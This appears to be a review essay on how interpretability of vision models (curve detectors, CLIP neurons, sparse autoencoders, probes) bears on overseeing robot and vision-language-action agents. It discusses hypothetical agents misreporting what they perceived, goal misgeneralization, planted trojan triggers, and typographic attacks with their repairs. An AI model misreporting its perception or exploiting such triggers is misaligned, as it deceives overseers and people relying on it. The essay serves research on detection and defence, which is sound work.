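# What vision-model interpretability can tell us about overseeing multimodal and embodied agents

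## Agents that see and act, and what an overseer needs to know

Interpretability research studies the computations inside a neural network to explain its outputs. Much of it concerns image models, which sort photographs into categories or match them with captions. Researchers have found units inside these models that respond to recognisable things such as curves or written words. Many newer systems use a network of this kind as the first stage of a larger system. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. A VLA learns a policy, a mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. The overseer is the person or system that checks the agent's behaviour and can correct or stop it.

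Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time, and makes 10,000 movements a day, still makes 100 mistakes a day. An overseer watching the robot may see a mistake without seeing its cause. With a traditional robot, engineers can inspect the models of motion and control they built. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that this isn't possible with a VLA, which is why these researchers and others look for explanations inside the network.

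### From camera image to movement

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table that has a can of alphabet soup, a carton of milk and a basket on it. A person tells the robot to put the soup can in the basket, and a camera photographs the table.

A VLM could answer a question about that photograph, such as where the can is. Its vision encoder first turns the image into lists of numbers. SigLIP, a common encoder, divides a picture 224 pixels square into 16 rows of 16 patches, each 14 pixels square. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) accordingly gives the output as 256 tokens. A token is a unit, such as an image patch or a fragment of a word, that the network handles as one list of numbers. The soup can might cover a dozen patches. A small network called the projector converts the patch tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and question as a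 single sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes this arrangement of encoder, projector and language model as standard for recent VLMs.

OpenVLA, an open robot model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), keeps the same arrangement but outputs movements. Its developers fine-tuned (further trained) a finished VLM on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Seven numbers describe each movement: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for how far it opens. For each number, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. They then overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary with these bins. To reach for the soup can, the model produces seven of these tokens instead of words.

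Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, use a two-stage output. Given a broad command such as "put the groceries away", the model first writes a subtask, perhaps "pick up the soup can". A separate and smaller network, the action expert, then generates a chunk of 50 consecutive movement steps. If o stands for the observation (camera images and joint positions), c for the command, s for the written subtask and a for the movements, the model factors its output as

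p(a, s | o, c) = p(s | o, c) · p(a | o, s)

so the command affects the movements only through the subtask. The action expert goes back to *π0* (2024), which added one with 300 million parameters to a VLM with 3 billion. It works by flow matching. In training, the system blends a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε to give τa + (1 − τ)ε, where τ runs from 0 to 1, and the expert learns to output the direction a − ε, which leads from the noise towards the demonstration. At run time it starts from noise and follows its own output for a few steps until a movement emerges.

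In this design, according to Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026), the action tokens can draw on the image, the instruction and any written reasoning, but none of these can draw on the action tokens within the same control step. The written subtask therefore cannot depend on the motion the expert then computes. An overseer who reads "pick up the soup can" learns what instruction the expert received, but has to look elsewhere to learn what the expert did with it.

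The agent then repeats the cycle. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes this process for RT-2, the 2023 model for which Google coined the term VLA. RT-2 received a prompt and a camera image and returned a string of numbers, and the arm moved a few inches. The model then received the same prompt with a new image, sometimes dozens of times for one task. A full run in which each action changes what the agent sees next is called a closed-loop rollout. Small errors can accumulate over such a run, so a result on single photographs may not hold for a working robot.

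### The encoders that robots share with image models

The most direct reason to expect findings about image models to carry over to these agents is that the agents reuse image models. OpenVLA contains two encoders that other groups had already trained, SigLIP and DINOv2. SigLIP, like the older CLIP, learned by matching pictures with captions, whereas DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. OpenVLA runs every image through both and combines their outputs, because DINOv2 supplies finer spatial information and SigLIP supplies more information about meaning. π0.5 starts from a VLM that combines the 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder with the Gemma language model (*PaliGemma*, 2024). Its successor in *π0.7* (2026) takes both its language model and its 400-million-parameter encoder from the newer Gemma 3. *Physical AI* finds the same basic design in almost every current VLA, usually with SigLIP or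 DINOv2 as the encoder.

But training changes the components it reuses. Earlier work on VLMs had found that freezing the encoder usually gave better results, but OpenVLA's developers found that fine-tuning it was crucial for robot control. They suspected that the original encoder did not capture enough fine spatial detail for precise control. The finished OpenVLA therefore contains a modified version of the SigLIP encoder that an image researcher might have studied, and a feature found in the original may have moved or disappeared. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on actions can degrade the visual representations a model started with.

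Fan and colleagues also built a VLA without a separate encoder. A light layer passes image patches directly into the network that processes the words. With the same action expert and robot data, it succeeded more often than two models with encoders on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. The models also differed in pretraining and size, so the researchers could not attribute the improvement to the missing encoder alone. When they swapped activations between observations, the predicted movements changed much more for early layers than for late ones. A study that examined only the final visual layer of such a model could therefore miss much of what guides the arm. If designs like this spread, the methods of image-model research will still apply, but its catalogues of features will be less useful. Even in today's encoder-based robots, a known feature is only a hypothesis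 until it is retested in the finished policy.

### What the overseer wants to know

An overseer wants to know whether an agent's report matches what the agent perceived. Here, an agent perceived something if its network computed that information from its input and later parts of the network could use it. This definition leaves open whether the agent experiences anything.

The overseer also wants to know whether the agent relies on spurious cues, which accompanied the right answer in training but don't make it right. If the soup can was on the left in every demonstration, for example, position would be a spurious cue, because reaching left would have worked as well as reaching for the soup.

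An overseer also needs to know what goal the agent's internal states represent. An agent may behave identically in training whether its goal is to get soup into the basket, to get any can into the basket, or to move the gripper to a fixed point above the table. If it then competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, this is called goal misgeneralization. Cues and goals can fail separately, so a policy may aim at the right object but recognise it by the wrong cue.

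The phrase "deceptive perception" muddles the question about reports, because it runs together three situations that need different checks.

In one case, the input misleads the agent. For example, somebody sticks a soup label on a tin of paint, the network represents the tin as soup, and the agent reports soup and puts the paint in the basket. The report matches the network's representation, but both are wrong, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The overseer needs to check the table independently, or to have evidence that the lettering alone was enough to produce the answer.

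In another case, the agent misreports what it perceived. The soup can has rolled onto the floor and the agent's activations encode this, but its text output is "the soup is in the basket". Comparing the activations with the report is the right check here. A mismatch does not by itself show that the agent intended to mislead, which would need separate evidence. VLMs are trained to predict the next word, and after an instruction to put soup in a basket, a sentence announcing success may simply be likely, whatever the image shows.

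In the remaining case, the overseer's own camera shows a false picture. The arm may block the view so that a can behind the basket appears to be inside it, or somebody may have replaced the live feed with old footage. A robot with a second camera on its wrist could represent the scene correctly, and even report it correctly, while the overseer trusts the screen and disbelieves the report. Activations would be most valuable in this case, as a second source of information about the table. But they are also hard to use here, because someone has to train the overseer's tools to recognize which activations mean "in the basket". If the training labels came from the misleading camera view, the tools will reproduce its errors.

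### Tools for looking inside

Activations are the internal numbers a network computes while processing one input, so each photograph of the table produces its own set. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing. A direction is a weighted combination of many of these numbers. For example, a soup-can feature would be a combination that rises when a soup can is in view and stays low otherwise. Researchers often search for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as recognising a soup can from its cylindrical shape and label.

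A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from a model's activations. A researcher might record activations for a thousand photographs, label each one by whether the can is in the basket, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups, without changing the model.

Other tools alter the model while it runs. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. If a robot is told to fetch the milk, but inserting activations from a soup-fetching run sends its arm to the soup, those activations carried something that determines the target. Ablation removes or zeroes some activations to see what depends on them. A researcher could zero the soup-can feature and check whether the arm still reaches the can. Steering changes activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction, for instance by strengthening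 the soup-can feature until the arm reaches for the can instead of the milk.

### Four findings of increasing strength

Studies that use these tools can establish very different amounts. Four findings are worth keeping apart, in rough order of difficulty:

1. The information is decodable: a probe or a similar method can read it from the activations.
2. It is causal: changing it changes what the agent says or does.
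3. The effect is specific: it comes from this information and not from disturbing the network in general, and unrelated abilities survive.
4. The reading is predictive: it forecasts behaviour in conditions that nobody used to build it.

Grant and colleagues found that information can be decodable from a model's activations yet make little difference to its behavior. They gave several VLAs different kinds of prompt, including correct, empty and negated instructions. A linear probe on each model's late layers could identify the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy. One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, is a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of action tokens (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). On LIBERO tasks where the scene makes the target obvious, it succeeded in 100% of runs with the correct instruction and 96% with an empty one. An overseer who found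 the instruction in the activations therefore could not conclude that the robot was following it.

That argument is incomplete, because a model that can do a task without an instruction might still follow one when given it. A result from π0.5 partly addresses this: when told not to do a task, the model did it anyway in 96.7% of 30 runs. But on tasks where the scene leaves the target ambiguous, removing the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 98% to 12%. Whether a policy uses a piece of information depends on the situation as well as the model, so a causal test on one set of tasks can't establish whether the policy uses that information on another.

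Causal effects can be uninformative too. When Grant and colleagues zeroed any single layer of X-VLA, a VLA with a billion parameters, success on LIBERO fell to 0%. The model evidently needs every layer, but this result doesn't show which layer represents the soup can. Showing that an effect is specific requires a comparison. In their patching experiments, they also inserted a random direction of the same magnitude at the same place. The arm then followed the other task no more often than chance, so the content of the inserted activations must have mattered.

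Prediction in new conditions is hard because so many things vary together in training. Grant and colleagues observe that an object and its usual location vary together in every feature a policy learns. A feature that responds to a can of soup may also respond to the spot where the can normally stands, and separating the two requires moving things, not collecting more data from the usual table. Shifting the basket by five centimetres was enough to make their soup-carrying policy miss it. *Physical AI*, discussing tests of robots' predictive models, advises keeping related frames from one run together when splitting data, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and counting them as separate trials greatly overstates the evidence. For the same reason, a probe's success on frames from runs in its training data is very weak evidence that it can predict in new conditions.

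How much an overseer needs to know depends on the job. An alarm that stops the robot can use a signal that only correlates with failure, as long as the signal still predicts failure in new rooms with new objects. An overseer who wants to correct the agent by editing its activations also needs causal and specific evidence, because editing something that only correlates with the fault won't fix it.

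## What inspection of image models has found

Much of the early work on features and circuits used InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It consists of layers of neurons, simple units that each compute a number from the numbers in the layer before. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours of studying such neurons one at a time to make three claims, which they described as speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that the connections between features form understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models.

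### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Feature visualisation was one of the main tools. A researcher picks a neuron, and a computer adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise that neuron's activation. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the image is causal evidence of what activates the neuron. For one family of neurons in an early layer, the images reliably showed curves.

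Olah and colleagues then checked this interpretation in other ways. The ImageNet photographs that activated these neurons most strongly contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial drawings of curves also activated them, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell as its neighbour's rose. Together, the neurons in the family responded to curves at every angle. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, concludes that if these neurons have a second function, it must be rare.

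The connections between neurons also support this interpretation. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. At each point on it, a simple detector whose curve runs in the same direction raises the activation, and one that runs in the opposing direction lowers it. Researchers could therefore read a method for detecting curves from the weights. Their reading passed a more demanding test than most later interpretations have. They set the weights of a replacement network by hand, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) found that the artificial neurons approximated the original ones across a range of radii and orientations.

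Other circuits detect more complex things. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and then both feed into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

But many neurons could not be interpreted this way. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found a possible cause in a circuit for cars. One layer contained a neuron that detected cars by looking for windows above and wheels below, but the next layer spread this information over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, with little confusion as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition makes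 circuits much harder to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

Olah and colleagues had only what they called anecdotal evidence that features recur across models. They had found curve detectors in four well-known image networks, along with detectors for boundaries between fine texture and smooth areas, which often mark the edge of an object. Some of these features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. All of these features belong to early layers, and it was an open question whether features in later layers, such as a soup-can detector, would also recur.

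### Neurons for people and ideas in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some neurons in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, respond to the same subject in different forms. A Spider-Man neuron, for example, responds to photographs of people in the costume, comic-book drawings and an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a neuron for people's faces in InceptionV1 did not respond significantly to drawings or text.

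The researchers classified a sample of 50 neurons from one late layer. They judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and 18% polysemantic with some interpretable parts, and could not interpret the other 6%. They made these judgements themselves after looking at the images that activated each neuron.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" closely examined a neuron for Donald Trump in the image model CLIP, using about 650 hand-labelled images. Among images that raised the neuron's activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. At lower levels it also responded to associates such as Mike Pence. An overseer could therefore interpret the neuron more confidently when its activation is high, and would have to choose and test a threshold to use it as a detector.

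Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons like these in every size of CLIP they examined, but the individual subjects recurred less reliably. Trump was the only person they found a neuron for in every model. Which people got one seemed to depend partly on chance and partly on how often they appeared in the training data, which dated from 2019. The researchers thought data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too. If the same pattern holds for robots, an overseer can expect to find curve detectors in a new model but will have to search again for the features that matter to the task.

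Searching single neurons can also miss information that a model represents. OpenAI researchers reported that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complex arrangement across many neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders look for such directions automatically. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic form. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a longer list of numbers, z, with one entry for each feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

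z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are offsets, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the sparsity rule, is the sum of the sizes of all the entries of z, multiplied by a constant λ. It penalizes using many features at once. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero.

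Suppose a patch of the soup-can photograph produces an activation of only two numbers, x = (3, 4), and an SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their encoder weights are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), their encoder offsets are 0, 0 and −2, and the decoder's offsets are zero. The encoder computes:

- feature 1: 3 − 4 + 0 = −1, which ReLU changes to 0
- feature 2: −6 + 4 + 0 = −2, which ReLU changes to 0
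- feature 3: 3 + 4 − 2 = 5

So z = (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. The SAE could also rebuild the patch perfectly from features 1 and 2, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1). But with λ = 0.1 the penalty would be 0.7 instead of 0.5, so training favours the single feature. A patch with activation (2, 0) activates only feature 1, giving z = (2, 0, 0).

A researcher might collect the patches with the highest values for feature 3, see soup labels in all of them, and call feature 3 the soup-label feature. That name is an interpretation added afterwards. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and features can do that without matching anything a person would recognise.

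### What makes a feature fire

Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on all 40 layers of DINOv2, one of the two encoders in OpenVLA. They tested whether any features matched categories such as whales or woodwind instruments, which are broader than ImageNet's own labels. For each feature, they took the ImageNet categories that activated it and found the smallest group in a standard hierarchy of nouns that contained them all. The feature's score was the share of that group's categories that activated it. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with six of the same number of random directions and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original units. The SAEs clearly found structure that random directions miss, although only about one feature in a thousand fitted the hierarchy this well. A feature for the colour red, for example, would fail this test but could still be useful to an overseer.

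SAE features can also lose information. A simple classifier did better with them than with DINOv2's original output on a set of difficult photographs (61.8% correct against 58.2%), but much worse on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same categories (66.3% against 75.2%). A monitor that reads only an SAE's features may miss information the encoder represents.

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images or patches where it is most active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) showed how this can mislead. The transformers in modern encoders mix information between patches at each layer, so something in one patch can activate a feature in another. In a CLIP encoder, the researchers found a feature that was most active on a patch of bare background floor. They traced its activation back through the network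 to the input and found that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture had caused it. The feature activated only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face, and the researchers named it "Despair".

A test of the tracing method started from a blank image and added the original patches one at a time. The feature's activation recovered faster when patches were added in order of traced influence than when the patches where the feature was most active came first. In a manual inspection of 100 features per layer, features that fired away from the patches that caused them to fire were rare in early layers but made up about 14% at layer 22, close to the encoder's output. A VLM or a robot policy takes its image representation from these late layers.

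Knowing where the cause lies may still not settle what the feature represents. Two features can respond to the same patch of a bird's wing, one to the presence of spots and the other to how dense they are. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, separate such cases by editing the feature and turning the result back into a picture. If h is the activation of a patch, z_k the value of feature k and w_k its direction, the edited activation is

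h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k

Setting γ to 1 leaves the feature unchanged, 0 removes it, and 2 doubles it. A separate network, trained to rebuild images from the encoder's patch activations, then turns the edited activations into an image.

Gu and colleagues tested whether these pictures improve explanations. They took 1,000 features at a time from SAEs on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, newer versions of the encoders in OpenVLA. A language model received some evidence about a feature, then predicted which of two new images, similar overall, would activate the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a collection of bird photographs and for ImageNet.

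| Evidence about the feature | Birds, DINOv3 | Birds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Images with high activation | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| High-activation images and edited pictures | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Images with high and with low activation | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| High, low and edited | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

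The edited pictures helped a little with birds but made DINOv3's results on ImageNet worse. Adding images in which the feature was inactive helped more. Written descriptions, which an overseer would most likely read in practice, did worst in three of the four columns. They were right only 60% of the time with bird photographs and SigLIP 2.

A smaller study shows how a plausible feature label can mislead. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on a network that identifies types of aircraft. One feature responded only to Boeing 737s, mainly to their rear landing gear but also to areas around the engine. Someone who labelled it "landing gear" and used it to check whether a plane's wheels were down would get no warning about any other aircraft.

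All these methods examine which inputs activate a feature. Finding out how the feature affects the model's output requires ablation and steering experiments like those researchers have run on whole agents, including experiments with SAEs in robot policies.

### Are the readings right?

An SAE can have many thousands of features, so researchers need an automatic way to judge them. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from work on language models. The method divides each image into 16 squares, and a captioning model describes each square. A language model reads the captions alongside a feature's activations in five images and proposes an explanation of the feature. It then predicts the feature's activation in every square of ten other images, using only the explanation and the captions of those squares. The feature's score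 is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues applied this to 27 combinations of SAE design, vision encoder and image collection. The SAEs' reconstructions accounted for between 89% and 99% of the variation in the activations, but the average interpretability score was never higher than 0.43, and in one case it was 0.02. Accurate reconstruction is evidently a poor indicator of whether people can understand the features.

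They also compared the score with the measures that researchers commonly report, and found no strong correlation with any of them. Among the common measures themselves, only three pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and two of these had the opposite sign from what theory predicts. For example, according to the theory behind SAEs, sparse features should have directions that are nearly at right angles, but the sparser SAEs in this study had more similar directions. A developer who picks an SAE because it does well on one of these measures therefore has little reason to think its features are easier to interpret.

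How much this counts against SAEs depends on whether the new score is a good measure. In a user study, people did the same explaining and predicting task, and their results correlated with the language model's at 0.62. But the study covered only two features, "branches" and "water", and the correlation came from 14 images, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Captions also omit visual detail, so a low score could mean that a feature is meaningless or that it represents a texture missing from the captions.

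Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs that had learned very little would do well on standard tests. They fixed part of each SAE at random values, or kept its directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single features identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits.

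Another experiment tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known directions, so that the directions each SAE recovered could be checked. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs found the common directions and missed the rare ones. That would be a serious flaw in a safety tool, because a hand in the gripper's path is also likely to be rare in training data.

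Korznikov and colleagues worked with language models and artificial data, so their figures may not carry over to vision. In Olson and colleagues' comparison, SAE features on DINOv2 beat random directions by 479 to 6, which suggests that at least some tests can distinguish the two. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for such tests systematically in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used image collections with existing human labels for attributes, and matched each attribute to the SAE features whose activity best fitted the labels. Several features can match one attribute, since an SAE may represent a striped belly with one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

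A match could still arise just because two things often occur together. The researchers therefore created pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped. If the matching is right, the features for "striped" should switch on and those for "plain" switch off. Of the measures they evaluated on CLIP and DINOv2, only their matching score and this paired-image test reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

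Telling a normal SAE from an untrained one is easier than the comparison Korznikov and colleagues made, because an untrained SAE is entirely random, while theirs had random parts but had otherwise learned from data. A measure could pass Klotz and colleagues' check and still fail to tell a normal SAE from a partly random one. Klotz and colleagues also found that larger SAEs matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the paired images, and they recommend moderate sizes. The paired images are the more useful test for an overseer. For a robot, one image could show a soup can in a basket on a table, and the other could show the same table with the can beside the basket.

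### Hunting for planted faults

Another way to judge interpretability tools is to hide a fault in a network and see whether the tools help people find it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this with 12 trojans, which are planted associations between a trigger in the image and a particular wrong answer. The researchers created them by further training an ImageNet classifier on data that included a small number of altered examples.

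The trojans had several types of trigger. A smiley-face patch anywhere in a picture made the network classify it as "bullfrog" 96% of the time. Redrawing a picture in the style of jaguar fur made the network classify it as "vizsla", a breed of dog, 98% of the time. Other triggers were ordinary objects. The network labeled photographs containing a fork "cicada" 31% of the time. The fork is the most realistic trigger and closely resembles a spurious cue, because networks also learn from ordinary training data to associate forks with food.

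Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. The test images already contained the trigger, which gave the methods a large advantage. Even so, most of them struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

They then tried nine feature-synthesis methods, two of which they had developed themselves. These methods need no examples of the trigger, because they construct images that push the network towards a chosen answer. If a smiley face is the hidden trigger for "bullfrog", something like it may appear in the image constructed for that answer. For each method, 100 people viewed the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best method reached 49%, and none worked for the style trojans.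 Images made for neurons inside the network were less helpful than images made for the final answer, which led the researchers to doubt how much one can learn about a model's overall behaviour from selected internal neurons.

The organisers of a follow-up competition challenged others to beat 49%. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that a team led by Yun set a new record. Contestants also had to identify four further triggers that the organisers had kept secret. Yun's team and another contestant, Nicolson, found all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Contestants still could not identify style trojans.

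This is real progress, and it suggests that the tools can work for ordinary objects. But both successful entries compared the altered network with one that had no trojans. Nicolson, for instance, listed concepts that affected only the altered network. An overseer rarely has a clean copy of a robot's policy, and any fault the robot learned from its original training data would be present in every copy. The contestants also knew that there were trojans to find. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to detect.

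### Have these tools found unknown faults?

Casper and colleagues planted faults because, they point out, interpretability has uncovered comparatively few previously unknown bugs, even though people often justify it by its promise to reveal how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions. They attribute the shortage partly to the methods' dependence on existing data. A method that explains a network's response to a collection of photographs can only reveal problems that those photographs trigger, and someone who has the photographs could simply run the network on them and look at its mistakes.

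Inspecting a model can reveal faults that nobody had to suspect in advance, and CLIP provides some of the best examples. OpenAI's researchers examined its neurons and found one for the Middle East that was associated with terrorism, and one that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. These associations are faults in what the model has learned, but they don't show how often its answers are wrong as a result. The researchers also found that a neuron for finance responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", and that they could use this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

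That last case is a typographic attack, in which written words or symbols mislead a vision model. It is less clear that these attacks were discovered by looking inside the model. According to the list of contributions in Goh and colleagues' article, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team discovered that it used text to classify images. Ordinary experiments might have revealed the same weakness.

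The report on the 2024 competition lists six other works, published between 2019 and 2023, that used interpretability tools to find new combinations of features that fool image classifiers. Together with the CLIP findings, they show that these methods can find unknown faults. In most of these works, though, researchers set out to make a classifier fail and used the tools to choose their attack. This approach is useful before a system is released, but an overseer would also want to learn about faults that nobody was trying to provoke.

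The search is even harder for robots. Feature synthesis needs a target output. A classifier has an output unit for each possible answer, but a VLA has no single unit for putting paint in the basket. That outcome depends on dozens of movements, each chosen after a new camera image, so someone looking for its trigger would first have to decide which movements to target.

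## Experiments with misleading text and altered images

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP has neurons that respond to both a picture of a subject and the written word for it, which helps explain how the label could override the object. Early defences against such typographic attacks retrained part of the model or added a trained component to it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) instead traced the weakness to particular parts of CLIP's encoder and switched them off. This is the best-documented case in which a finding about an image model's internals led to a repair.

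### Tracing the weakness

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing a summary of it with each candidate label, such as "apple" or "iPod", and choosing the closest match. The summary comes from the class token, an extra token that the encoder processes alongside the image patches. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between tokens. A head assigns each token an attention weight, with the weights adding up to one, and copies information in proportion to these weights.

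Hufe and colleagues first looked for the layers where written words enter the class token, which summarizes the image. They printed the name of a wrong category on each picture in ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and trained two linear probes on the token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed word. Accuracy for objects rose gradually through the encoder, while accuracy for words stayed low in the first half, then rose sharply, passing 99% at the last layer in every size of CLIP they tested. The attention steps accounted for the increases, so the researchers searched for the attention heads responsible.

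They added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little text, so that they knew which patches held the words. Each head then received a score:

T = Σₓ [ Σ_(text patches) Aₜ(x) / Σ_(all patches) Aₜ(x) ]

Here Aₜ(x) is the share of the head's attention on patch t of image x when it updates the class token. Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its attention on the class token, 0.3 on the patches showing the word "iPod" and 0.2 on the rest of the apple. That image adds 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 to the head's score.

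A high score only shows where a head's attention goes, so the researchers added a causal test. They went down the ranking, zeroed each head's contribution to the class token in turn, and kept the ablation if it raised accuracy on the pictures with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point, or after a long run of heads brought no improvement. This selected 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and no more than about 10% of heads in any model.

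### What the repair gained and cost

On the pictures with printed words, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 percentage points depending on the size of the model, recovering 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures fell by 0.7 points at most, and the largest loss on any ordinary collection was 1.7 points, on types of aircraft. The repair also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three collections of photographs of objects with sticky notes, which were not used to choose the heads. In a medical model based on CLIP, added text cut the accuracy of melanoma detection on one collection from 84% to 62%, and a version of the repair brought it back to 81%.

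This evidence is unusually complete for the field. Words can be decoded from the class token, changing the heads changes the answer while leaving most other recognition intact, and the effect extends to new photographs. Hufe and colleagues could also vary how vulnerable the model was. Attacks succeeded less often when they forced the selected heads to put more attention on the class token itself, and more often when they forced the attention back onto the patches.

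One of the paper's side experiments matters for building an alarm for misleading text. A linear probe perfectly separated the pictures with added words from the originals, but it had learned superficial marks of the printing and ignored many watermarks and labels already in the originals. The attention pattern of a single selected head separated the two sets less well, mainly because it also responded to the text already in the originals.

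The repair reduces the models' ability to read. On a test of reading single words, the repaired models scored between 8 and 30 points lower than the originals, and the researchers advise against using them where text matters.

A simpler defence protected CLIP better than Dyslexify did. The researchers ran an ordinary text detector on each picture and blurred any text it found before passing the picture to CLIP. This beat Dyslexify on the attacked pictures by between 2 and 11 points for all five model sizes, and changed ordinary accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. Blurring has to run on every image, whereas the ablation is done once and adds no computation when the model runs. But blurring requires no knowledge of CLIP's attention heads.

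### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs a large set of labelled pictures, because it checks accuracy after each ablation. It also relies on attention, and a head can attend to a text patch while passing on something other than the word. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, a paper accepted at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), addressed both problems. They took random directions in each head's output and calculated, for every patch j,

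Aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

where Aⱼ is the head's attention to the patch, Vⱼ is how strongly the patch's information points along the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all tokens. The result is positive if more attention to that patch would strengthen the direction. A head's score compares the average positive value on text patches with that on other patches. The method selects heads that score well above the average for their layer. It needs 1,280 unlabelled images with added text and takes less than a minute per model. Across five sizes of CLIP and four collections of attacked images, accuracy rose by 7.7 to 36.1 points, at an average cost of about half a point on ordinary pictures.

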